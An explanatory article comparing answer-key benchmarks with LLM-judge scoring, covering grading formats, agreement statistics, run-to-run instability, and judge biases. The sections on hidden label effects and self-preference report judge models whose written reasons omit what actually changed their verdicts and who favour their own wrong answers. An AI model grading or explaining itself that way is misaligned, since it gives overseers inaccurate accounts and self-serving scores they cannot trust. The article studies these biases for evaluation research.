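# Ground-truth benchmarks and LLM judges: how they compare, and why judge models are biased and hard to train

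## Scoring with an answer key and scoring with a language model

A benchmark is a set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the results, that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. Most of these systems are now large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text and write replies to the text users send them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, divides a benchmark into a phenomenon to be measured, a task that stands in for it, and a metric that turns the answers into numbers. In the GSM8K benchmark, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the correct one.

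The metric can take two broad forms. The first compares each answer with the ground truth, which is the correct result for that item, fixed independently of any grader's opinion. An answer key stores the ground truth as a number, a letter, a string of text or a set of tests, and a program checks each answer against it. A task is verifiable if a program can check its answers this way. The second form uses a prompt (a written instruction) to have another language model, called an LLM judge, score the answer or compare it with another answer. Most judges are general-purpose models, but some are trained judges, which developers have fine-tuned, or trained further, to grade.

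*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the study that most current work on LLM judges builds on, includes a short maths question that illustrates the difference. The task is to find the total price when Benjamin buys 5 copies of a science-fiction novel at 20 dollars each, 3 copies of a history book at 30 dollars each and 2 copies of a philosophy book at 45 dollars each. The ground truth is 100 + 90 + 90 = 280 dollars. Two models got it wrong, one answering 115 dollars and the other 295.

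### Scoring against a key

To score a model with an answer key, an evaluator sends it each question, and a program extracts the final answer from the reply and compares it with the key. The score is the average result over all questions. Extracting the answer can be difficult because the model may write several paragraphs before giving a number.

In exact matching, the evaluator tells the model where to put the answer. The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, describes how this worked for a mathematics competition. The prompt asked for the answer inside a "boxed" typesetting command, and a script extracted the contents, put them in a standard form and compared them with the key. For the bookstore question, such a script would compare only "295" with "280" and return 0, regardless of the explanation around the number.

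The same question becomes multiple choice if the evaluator lists 115, 280, 295 and 370 dollars as options A to D and stores "B" as the key. Artificial Analysis instructs the model to end with a line such as "Answer: B" and finds the letter with a regular expression, a pattern for searching text. If the model ignores the format, the program tries eight fallback patterns to find the letter elsewhere. It takes the last match, since a model may correct itself partway through. A model that guesses at random among four options will be right about a quarter of the time.

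For code, the key is a set of unit tests, small programs that run the submitted code and check its output. Suppose the evaluator asks for a function that takes a list of quantities and prices and returns the total. One test could run it on Benjamin's purchases and check that it returns 280, and another could run it on an empty basket and check that it returns 0. A function that always returned 280 would pass the first test and fail the second. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, a task counts as solved only if every test passes.

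Code can check whether a reply follows some instructions even when it cannot check whether the content is right. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses about 500 prompts built around 25 types of such instructions, such as a minimum word count or a keyword that must appear three times. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025) gives the example of a prompt that asks for advice on stress with at least 3 bullet points and fewer than 100 words. The checker receives those two numbers and returns true or false for each instruction. If the bookstore prompt asked for a reply of under twenty words, the eight-word reply that gave 295 dollars would pass even though the sum is wrong. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) adds that code can check only what is visible in the output. It cannot check whether a model obeyed an instruction to read each file individually, because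 the text does not show how the model read the files.

The last step is to average the results. When an evaluator allows one attempt per question and repeats the whole run, the usual score is pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k, where each p is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and k is the total number of attempts.

### Scoring with a judge

*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) lists a judge's inputs as the answer to be evaluated, the type of evaluation, the criteria and, optionally, a reference answer. The judge returns a result, often with an explanation and sometimes with advice on how to improve the answer. Zheng and colleagues set out three judging formats that are still in general use.

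In pairwise judging, the judge sees one question and two answers. Zheng and colleagues told the judge to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and then print a machine-readable code for "A is better", "B is better" or a tie. They gave the bookstore question and its two wrong answers to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. GPT-4 worked out the three subtotals correctly, but added 100, 90 and 90 to get 295 and declared the second answer right. When they gave GPT-4 the question without the answers, it correctly answered 280. They concluded that the answers had misled it. The best possible verdict here was a tie, which would not have shown that both answers were wrong.

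Verdicts in this format can also change when the order of the two answers is swapped. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. The number of pairs to compare also grows quickly, since n models make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 15 for six models and 210 for twenty-one.

In single-answer judging, the judge receives the question and one answer, and returns a rating from 1 to 10. It should give the reply of 295 dollars a low rating, but the prompt does not define the difference between a 3 and a 6. Zheng and colleagues warned that such ratings may miss small differences between answers and are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts if the judge model changes. The two formats can also disagree. Li and colleagues note that a judge may rate one answer 5 and another 4, then fail to pick the first when comparing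 them side by side.

Reference-guided judging adds the correct answer, or a model answer, to the prompt. It can be combined with either of the other formats. For the bookstore question, the prompt would include the reference answer, 280, alongside the two answers being judged, 115 and 295, and would instruct the judge to compare each with the reference before deciding. The judge would then not have to do most of the arithmetic.

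A language model can replace the program that compares responses with an answer key and be given very little discretion. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of expert-level questions, has a judge prompt that Artificial Analysis reproduces. The prompt instructs the judge to extract the final answer and check whether it matches the correct one, and forbids it to solve the problem or argue for a different answer. If the correct answer is $280, the judge would output "no" for 295 and "yes" for "two hundred and eighty dollars", which a strict string comparison would reject.

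A judge can also work from a rubric, a written list of criteria that it applies one by one. For the bookstore question, a rubric might give one point for each correct subtotal and one for the sum. GPT-4's faulty explanation would have earned three points out of four.

### What ground truth is not

Human preference is the most common substitute for ground truth in benchmark documentation. In *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), an analysis of votes on pairs of model answers, people picked the correct answer to a maths problem only 74% of the time. When both answers were correct, they still chose a winner in 56% of cases, and their choice seems to have depended partly on the explanations in the answers. The analysis took its correctness labels from two models and kept only the 2,143 cases where the labels matched, so these percentages are approximate. *Search Arena* (2025), a collection of more than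 12,000 votes on models that search the web, explicitly does not treat the preferred answer as the correct one. When three experts re-judged a sample of 100 votes, they agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% expected by chance.

A reference answer written by a model is not ground truth, although the prompt may present it as such. In their reference-guided test, Zheng and colleagues first had GPT-4 answer each maths question on its own, then put that answer into the judge's prompt. This considerably reduced GPT-4's grading errors. Its own answer to the bookstore question is correct, but on a question it could not solve, the prompt would have presented a wrong answer as the standard.

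Finally, evaluators can use the verdict of a stronger model, and often they have nothing better. Unlike the sum of Benjamin's purchases, the verdict depends on which model gives it. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the grader models on three of its benchmarks with a more capable one. Most models' scores on the company's overall index changed by less than a point, and one rose by 2.7 points. The same release updated a fourth benchmark, so the new grader may not account for all of these changes.

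### Why judges arose

Before 2023, researchers could score open-ended writing by paying people to rate it or by running a program that counted the words it shared with a reference text. Human rating was slow and expensive. Counting shared words worked poorly for questions with many good answers, and most of the questions chatbots received were of that kind.

Because of this, the standard tests hardly distinguished chatbots tuned for conversation from the raw models underneath, although users strongly preferred the chatbots. Zheng and colleagues started from this mismatch, and it appears clearly in their own results. Training the small model LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 good conversations raised its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 35.2 to 37.3, while its average rating from GPT-4 on open-ended questions rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10.

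Those questions make up MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, roleplay, maths and coding. A typical item asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence begins with the letter A. A program could check the first letters in the rewrite, but the original post has no answer key, and it is hard to imagine one.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether a model could replace human readers as a judge. They collected answers from six models, and 58 raters, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of those answers. GPT-4 judged all the pairs too. The researchers then measured the agreement rate, which is the share of items on which a judge's verdict matches the ground truth or, as in this study, a human verdict.

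| First-turn answers on MT-Bench | GPT-4 and a human | Two humans | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties left out | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |

GPT-4 thus agreed with a human rater about as often as two raters agreed with each other. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous models, it agreed with the crowd 87% of the time when ties were excluded. The result made LLM judging respectable, which was reasonable because the alternative was to pay for thousands more human votes.

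The 85% figure covers only comparisons in which GPT-4 and the human both picked a winner and GPT-4 kept its choice when the answers swapped positions, which removes many of the close calls. Agreement also ranged from 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% for models far apart. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that happens by chance, with κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a κ of only about 0.48. Ties probably explain much of the drop. The 66% agreement in the table, which includes ties, gives a κ of 0.49 with chance agreement of 33%, whereas 85% with chance agreement of 50% would give 0.70. The same calculation gives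 0.45 for two humans with ties included, so GPT-4 still agrees with humans about as well as they agree with each other.

These figures don't measure whether the judge recognises a correct answer, because nobody asked the raters to identify one. *JudgeBench* (2024), a later test of judges, uses difficult pairs of answers that differ in factual or logical correctness. Norman and colleagues ran their judges on both MT-Bench and JudgeBench. Excluding ties, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B matched the human vote on MT-Bench 84% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did so 85% of the time. On JudgeBench, Llama scored 66% and Claude scored 96%. A team that chose its judge by agreement with human preferences would not have seen this gap. Zheng and colleagues recommended using preference benchmarks alongside the older tests of capability. They also reported several kinds of judge bias, meaning an average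 difference between the score a judge gives a model and the score the model deserves.

### Where each method is used in 2026

Answer keys were still the norm among the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed from the literature through 2024. Exact matching provided at least part of the score for 81.3% of them, while 17.1% used an LLM judge and only 3.1% relied on a judge alone.

Evaluations of the strongest models now use both methods. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, used seven benchmarks. Programs scored five of them by running tests on software tasks, executing submitted code on mathematics problems, and checking whether a model had captured a hidden "flag" or reached set milestones in simulated cyberattacks. An LLM judge scored the other two, HLE and HealthBench. HealthBench is a set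 of medical conversations with rubrics that physicians designed.

The November 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis index, which combines nine benchmarks into one number, shows a similar spread:

| Who or what does the grading | Benchmarks | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that run tests or inspect the final state of a simulated system | Terminal-Bench 4.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, AutomationBench-AA | 30% |
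| An official grading server for functions, formulas and numbers | CritPt v2 (physics) | 10% |
| A language model that compares the answer with a known one | AA-Omniscience, HLE-Diamond | 25% |
| Tests, plus an LLM judge with a rubric | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% |
| An LLM judge with a rubric | GDP.pdf | 5% |
| LLM judges using rubrics and pairwise comparison | AA-Briefcase (business projects) | 15% |

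About two thirds of the index's weight therefore comes from evaluations scored against known answers or tests, although a language model does the comparison for 25 points of that weight. The index no longer includes plain multiple-choice benchmarks; the company dropped MMLU-Pro in January and GPQA Diamond in September.

A single benchmark can score different questions in different ways. *JFinBench* (2026), built from Japanese financial certification exams, extracts multiple-choice letters with a regular expression, sends short answers to a judge that accepts equivalent phrasings, gives partial credit for each correct blank on a form, and grades essays by the share of the key's main points they cover. For the 615 open-ended questions in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), a small judge model is given a reference solution and awards 0 or 1 for each item on a checklist.

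Judges that use tools to check a model's work are also becoming more common. When a model has edited files or changed a database, its written reply may not show whether the work succeeded. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that reopen the files, query the database, rerun the code or look up a source before they give a verdict.

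## What each kind of score tells the reader

A score is interpretable to the extent that a reader can work out from it what the model did. An interpretable score should meet four criteria. It should have a fixed unit, so that a point means the same thing wherever it appears. A second team grading the same answers should get the same score. A reader should be able to audit any verdict by finding out why the answer passed or failed. And the score should keep its meaning when the evaluator changes the grader or the models being compared.

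A score can pass all four tests and still measure the wrong thing. Measurement theory, a framework from the social sciences, distinguishes reliability from validity, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) applies it to LLM judges. The paper calls a measurement reliable if repeating it gives consistent results, and valid if the scores reflect the concept researchers meant to measure. Random errors reduce reliability, and systematic errors reduce validity.

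### The unit

A model that scores 70% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions with an answer key answered 700 of them correctly. If the questions are a random sample of the kind the benchmark covers, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. The model would therefore probably score between 67% and 73% on all such questions.

Now suppose a judge compares the model's answers with another model's on 1,000 prompts, and the model's win rate is 70%. The sampling error is no larger than before, but it is less clear what the win rate counts. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, two popular benchmarks of this type, count a win as 1, a tie as a half and a loss as 0, so a 70% win rate could come from 700 wins and 300 losses, or from 400 wins and 600 ties.

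Neither breakdown gives the number of correct answers. If both models got every question wrong, one could still win 70% of the time, just as GPT-4 picked a winner between two wrong answers to the bookstore question. The win rate also depends on the opponent. Arena-Hard compares every model with a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, and AlpacaEval 2 uses a version from November of that year. A 70% win rate therefore means that a particular judge, given a particular prompt, tended to prefer the model's answers to those of a particular opponent.

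A point on a rating scale has an even less fixed meaning. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at how researchers had used judges to rate fluency in SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries. The original human raters had compared several summaries side by side and rated each from 1 to 5. One later paper had its judge rate from 1 to 3, with a description of each level. Another tried both 1 to 5 and 1 to 100, and a third asked for a number from 1 to 10 without defining fluency. A fluency score of 3 is therefore the highest possible on the 1-to-3 scale but near the bottom of the 1-to-10 and 1-to-100 scales.

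### Repeating the measurement

A program that compares stored answers with a key returns the same score every time. An LLM judge adds variation because it may give a different verdict on the same answer. Asking the model the questions again may also change its answers, but this affects both methods equally.

Much of this variation depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate at which repeated verdicts disagreed from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini. For GPT-4.1-mini the rate fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%, and on one of the 29 questions it was still 50% at temperature 0.

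A judge model's verdict on the same input can change between runs even at temperature 0, where in principle the model always picks the most likely next word. One probable reason is that cloud servers process many users' requests together, and the grouping can affect the order in which their chips add numbers. Because computers round each sum, a different order can give a slightly different total, which is sometimes enough to change a close choice between two words.

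Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured how much variation remains at temperature 0. Ayyagari, a researcher at Google, collected one fixed set of answers from ten models and had four judges grade every item ten times. If a judge picks one outcome in *a* of the ten runs and another outcome in the rest, the share of pairs of runs that disagree is a(10 − a)/45. A 9–1 split gives 20% and a 7–3 split gives 47%. The middle columns of this table show the average of that share over all comparisons:

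| Judge | Disagreement on Arena-Hard | Disagreement on AlpacaEval 2 | Average MT-Bench rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% | 9.58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 7.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% | 8.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | not completed | 7.64 |

These averages combine many stable verdicts with a few very unstable ones. Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, any two runs disagreed with each other about 40% of the time. These comparisons are presumably the close calls, which matter most when two models are of similar quality.

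In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) report a higher figure, with a judge changing its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at temperature 0. They work at the software company EPAM Systems and were testing models on converting Oracle databases to PostgreSQL. Their figure counts every item whose verdict changed, so it is more comparable to Gemini's 12.5% than to its 4.9%. It also comes from one judge on a specialised task. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports rates of 2% to 9% for leading judges when researchers repeated the prompt or added a random string to it.

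Unstable verdicts affect rankings less than these figures might suggest, because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out over hundreds of prompts. Gemini put the same models in its top three and top five in all ten of Ayyagari's runs, but Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of all pairs of runs. No judge had a model beating the benchmark's baseline in one run and losing to it in another.

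Ayyagari also estimated how many pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were too close to separate. With Gemini as the judge on Arena-Hard, six of the nine pairs were too close, and the count stayed at six when Ayyagari removed the judge's own variation from the calculation. Most of the uncertainty came from the limited sample of prompts, so a benchmark with an answer key and only 500 questions would have the same problem.

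Running a judge several times and averaging its scores can reduce random variation, but it doesn't correct errors that the judge makes consistently. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that judges gave essays highly repeatable scores that were wrong in a direction specific to each judge. The study's standard of accuracy was the typical gap between two trained human raters, and the best judge met it on only one of four sets of essays.

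### Auditing a verdict

To audit a verdict from an answer key, a reader needs the question, the model's reply, the answer the program extracted, and the key. The audit may reveal an error in the evaluator. LiveBench (2024), a benchmark that uses only answer keys, dropped one of its reasoning tasks in June 2024 because ambiguous parsing of the replies had produced misleading results. Anyone with the replies and the scoring code could confirm such an error.

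A judge's written explanation sometimes offers the same opportunity. For example, GPT-4's explanation for the bookstore question showed where its arithmetic went wrong. But an explanation can also leave out what changed the verdict.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding false labels to texts. The researchers took 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of creative texts from LitBench. In one version, a label under each text dated it to 1950 or 2025. Each of six judges chose the better text and gave a short reason. The researchers then swapped the labels, left the texts unchanged, and asked again.

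The study measured how much swapping the date labels changed the share of pairs in which the judge chose the first text. If, out of 100 pairs, a judge chose the first text 80 times when it was labeled 2025 and 50 times when it was labeled 1950, the shift would be 30 percentage points. The study also counted how often the judge mentioned the date when explaining its choice.

GPT-4o's choices shifted towards the "newer" text by 30 points on ELI5 and 16 points on LitBench, but it never mentioned the date in its reasons. Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points on LitBench, and it never mentioned the date either. On ELI5, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B cited the date in 46% and 57% of their reasons, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. On LitBench, both models' choices shifted by about 30 points, and they almost never cited the date.

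A date can be a fair consideration for a factual question, because an explanation from 1950 may be out of date, but it is harder to defend as a reason for preferring one story to another. Labels that described the author as educated or uneducated also had strong effects. Source labels such as "human" or "AI" mattered less to GPT-4o, whose choices on ELI5 shifted by only 6 points, which could be chance with 100 pairs. The judges had room for only a concise reason, which may explain some of the omissions from their reasons, and all six are now old models.

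A reader who had only Claude 3 Haiku's explanations for LitBench would have found no sign of the 71-point shift. To learn what influences a judge, an auditor has to change one thing in the prompt and see whether the verdict changes, as Marioriyad and colleagues did. This takes much more work than looking up an answer, and it reveals only the influences the auditor thought to test.

### Changing the grader or the comparison models

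Adding a new model to a benchmark with an answer key doesn't change the accuracy of the models already on it. It also shouldn't matter who writes the scoring program, as long as the program parses the replies correctly. A win rate, however, can change if the evaluator replaces either the opponent or the judge.

The last column of the table shows how much the choice of judge can affect the score. All four judges rated the same answers from the same ten models, yet their average ratings ranged from 7.64 to 9.58. Two studies using different judges could therefore report MT-Bench scores almost two points apart for equally good models.

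This might not change a ranking if each judge were equally strict with every model. Ayyagari checked by counting how many of the 45 possible pairs among ten models two judges put in opposite orders. On Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed on about 8 pairs, and Gemini and Sonnet 4.6 disagreed on about 13. Even the two versions of Sonnet disagreed on about 5. The judges agreed much more often on AlpacaEval 2, where Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 disagreed on about one pair. The Arena-Hard figures may be too high, because a length limit cut off some answers and the judges may have treated these differently.

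Ayyagari also drew up 15 expected results, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. Twelve held in every run with Gemini as judge, but only eight held in every run with all four judges. The judges disagreed mostly about the middle of the rankings, and all four agreed on the best model. Comparing the judges with human votes would not show which one to trust, since a judge can agree with people on most pairs of answers and still rank the models wrongly.

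Companies can also withdraw judge models. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the older one became unavailable on Google's cloud platform during the study. Once that happens to a judge, nobody can score a new model on the old scale, whereas an answer key stays usable as long as someone keeps the file.

This advantage is smaller when a language model compares the answers with the key, because a new grader may accept phrasings that the old one rejected. It disappears if the questions change, and they must change regularly for the benchmark to remain useful for testing models that have seen the old ones in training.

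### LiveBench

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) uses only questions with an objectively correct answer, to avoid the biases of judges. It also replaces its questions regularly to avoid contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions.

The 2024 version had 1,000 questions in 18 tasks, covering maths, coding, reasoning, language, instruction following and data analysis. Many tasks were designed so that a program could produce the answer key along with the question. For one task, a program inserted spelling mistakes into the abstract of a recent scientific paper and the model had to correct them, so the original abstract was the key. For another, a program shuffled the sentences of a film synopsis and the model had to restore their order.

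Each LiveBench update replaced about a sixth of the questions, so the full set was replaced roughly every six months. White and colleagues kept new questions private for a month, then published them with the models' answers and the scoring code. The first two updates hardly affected the rankings, with a correlation above 0.997 between each version and the next. The average score fell by about 1.2% over the two updates, so a LiveBench score should be reported with its date.

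White and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 1, averaged these scores within each task, averaged the tasks within each category, and then averaged the six categories. The overall score is therefore also not quite the share of questions answered correctly. OpenAI's o1-preview led the 2024 table with 64.7, but readers could see from the category scores that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was well ahead of it in coding, at 67.1 to 50.8.

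White and colleagues compared LiveBench scores with those from two benchmarks based on preferences. The correlation was 0.91 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, and 0.88 with Arena-Hard, where GPT-4 was the judge. Models that did well on one benchmark therefore generally did well on the others. But two GPT-4 models did substantially better on Arena-Hard than on LiveBench, and White and colleagues thought the likely cause was GPT-4's known bias as a judge.

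That explanation is plausible, but the comparison cannot confirm it. Arena-Hard uses questions from Chatbot Arena's users, and the GPT-4 models may simply have been better at those than at LiveBench's puzzles. To isolate the judge's effect, a researcher would have to change only the judge and keep the questions and answers the same. White and colleagues also ran a small, separate test of GPT-4-Turbo as a judge of hard maths and reasoning answers, but it concerns how capable a judge needs to be.

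LiveBench has continued to grow since then. *Position* (Oh, 2026) analysed a snapshot from 23 December 2025, when the leaderboard listed 58 models and the benchmark had 21 tasks in seven categories. The top model led the second by 1.04 points, or 1.41%, which implies top scores of about 74. The UK government's Inspect Evals library includes a version of LiveBench that other evaluators can run. LiveBench is not among the nine benchmarks in the November 2026 Artificial Analysis index.

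Oh's analysis also shows that a difference in average accuracy may mean little. Oh compared every pair among the top 20 models, and in 44% of pairs the higher scorer's lead failed at least one of three checks. To pass, the lead had to be more than negligible compared with how much it varied between tasks, the higher scorer had to win on more than 60% of tasks, and the order had to stay the same when any four of the 21 tasks were removed. The answer key fixed what counted as correct on each question, but many of the rankings still depended on which tasks were included.

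### What a right-or-wrong mark leaves out

Defenders of LLM judges can reply that an accurate score may not be very useful. An answer key gives 0 to both 115 dollars and 295 dollars. A good judge could add that the second answer has all three subtotals right and only the final sum wrong, which is more useful than the zero to a developer who wants to improve the model.

The hidden effect of labels only partly weakens this argument. A judge's comment may correctly identify what is wrong with an answer even if it leaves out why the judge preferred that answer. A reader can check a comment such as "the final addition is incorrect" without knowing how the judge reached its verdict. Comments on tone or creativity are harder to check.

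A precise accuracy figure may also measure the wrong thing. Part of LiveBench scores summaries of news articles only on whether they obey instructions such as a word limit, so an inaccurate summary can get full marks. White and colleagues acknowledge that they had to leave out open-ended requests, such as one for a travel guide to Hawaii. A model's LiveBench score is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles many ordinary requests. Wrong answer keys and leaked questions can also distort an accuracy figure. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) finds that leaked questions account for part of some recent models' scores.

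Judges may not measure the right thing either. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that judges' scores often reflect a different interpretation of a criterion from the one in the prompt, and that they mix separate qualities such as fluency and relevance. For example, a judge's fluency score for a travel guide may partly reflect whether the guide was on topic.

Grynets and colleagues found that a check can measure the wrong thing even when it doesn't use a judge. A program can easily test whether converted database code installs without errors, and anyone can repeat and audit the result, but a clean install proved little about whether the code worked as intended. When they checked 216 pieces of converted code against a real Oracle database, they could show that only 108 were correct. The database was a better source of ground truth, and they used judges only for criteria that a program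 could not compute.

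## Judges that favour their own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. It is one possible reason why the GPT-4 models scored unusually high on Arena-Hard, which GPT-4 judged.

A judge may give its own answer a high mark for one of three reasons. The answer may really be better. The question may be too hard for the judge, so that it gives wrong answers high marks whichever model wrote them. Or the judge may favour the answer because it is its own, even though another model's answer is equally good.

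Win rates alone cannot show whether a judge favours its own answers because it is biased or because they are better. A model that solves 90% of a set of maths problems should choose its own answers more often than those of a model that solves 50%, but simply counting its votes will make it look biased.

### The self-recognition hypothesis

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models favour their own text because they can recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 each summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections that also contain human-written summaries. The researchers then showed each model an article with two summaries, one of them its own, and asked which was better. In a separate test, they asked the model which summary it had written. They asked each question twice, swapping the order of the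 summaries, and averaged the probabilities the model gave each summary.

The study had no quality ratings to compare the judges' choices with. It inferred that some of the preference was undeserved because the scores of two rival judges added up to more than 1. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries an average probability of 0.7 against GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own 0.6 against GPT-4's. The total is 1.3, so on some articles each model must rate its own summary more favourably than the other model does, and they cannot both be right.

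Without extra training, GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so with more than 90% accuracy. Models that recognised their own summaries better also preferred them more strongly, and the relationship was roughly linear. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels, followed the same relationship.

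Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that this doesn't settle the cause. Some other property of the models could cause both recognition and preference, and a model that prefers its own summary may be right. Swapping the order of the two summaries also reversed GPT-4's preference in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

With an answer key, researchers can check whether a judge is right to prefer its own answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used MMLU, MATH500 (500 maths problems) and MBPP+ (programming tasks with tests). Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents. Each judge compared every pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

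The largest Qwen model, Qwen2.5-72B, chose its own answer in 55% of all comparisons on MATH500, and this choice was usually justified. When exactly one of the two answers was correct and the model chose its own, its own was the correct one 96.57% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the opponent's was right, it still chose its own in 86% of cases on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. Favouring one's own answer when it is objectively worse is called harmful self-preference.

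Both MATH500 percentages can be true because the judge model was seldom wrong on a problem that its opponent got right. Suppose there are 1,250 comparisons with exactly one correct answer, and the judge wrote the correct one in 1,200 of them. If it picks its own answer in all 1,200 and in 43 of the other 50, then it is right in 1,200 of the 1,243 cases where it picks its own answer, or 96.5%. It also picks its own wrong answer in 43 of the 50 cases where its opponent was right, or 86%.

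On MATH500 and MMLU, the models that solved more problems were more accurate judges overall, but they were also more likely to vote for their own answer on the problems they got wrong. This harmful self-preference looks like a bias that grows as models improve.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, questioned this reading. They start from a formula that splits a judge's bias towards itself into two parts:

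bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

Acc is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better. ILSP, for illegitimate self-preference, is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse. LSP, for legitimate self-preference, is the same probability when its answer is better. The first product is the expected share of all comparisons in which the judge votes for its own answer although it is worse, and the second is the expected share in which the judge fails to vote for its own answer although it is better.

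A judge with Acc = 0.6, ILSP = 0.5 and LSP = 0.9 has an unearned credit of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and a missed credit of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so its bias is 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.14. It votes for itself 74% of the time but should do so only 60% of the time.

A coin flip would also produce an ILSP of 0.5. A judge that recognised good answers on easy questions and guessed on hard ones could have a bias of 0.14 without favouring itself. To distinguish guessing from self-preference, Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, kept the better answer as the opponent, and asked the judge again.

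If the judge in the example votes for the other model's wrong answer with probability 0.45, only 0.05 of its ILSP is specific to its own work. Self-preference then accounts for 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 of the unearned credit, and misjudging hard questions accounts for the remaining 0.18. If that probability is 0.10 instead, self-preference accounts for 0.16 and misjudging hard questions for 0.04.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this check to reproductions of four earlier studies, with 37,448 queries in total. About half of the earlier findings, 51%, stayed statistically significant. These are some of the results:

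| Judge and task | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over votes for another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, everyday prompts (AlpacaEval) | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, everyday prompts | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B, everyday prompts | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH500 | 30.6% | −5.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
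| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

On everyday prompts, the smallest Qwen model chose its own worse answer most often (middle column), but it was close to guessing and treated its own answers no differently from others'. The 32B model chose its own worse answer less than half as often, yet it had the largest excess of the three. Ranking these judges by the middle column alone would put them in the wrong order.

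The last row gives a reason to doubt the 2024 experiment. Given two summaries that had each lost to the same opponent, GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own than for the other model's. This doesn't refute the experiment, because the row covers only 104 such summaries and a single model, GPT-5.2, decided which summaries had lost.

The correction reduced the measured rate of harmful self-preference by 89.6% on average, a share that Roytburg and colleagues attribute to the judges' uncertainty on hard questions. But the average includes reductions of more than 100%, which arise when a judge favours the other model's wrong answer, so it does not mean that every judge's self-preference fell by nine tenths. Seven of eleven judges still showed significant excess self-preference on MMLU, and two large Qwen models did so even on MATH500, although the figure for Qwen2.5-72B covers only the 20 problems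 it got wrong.

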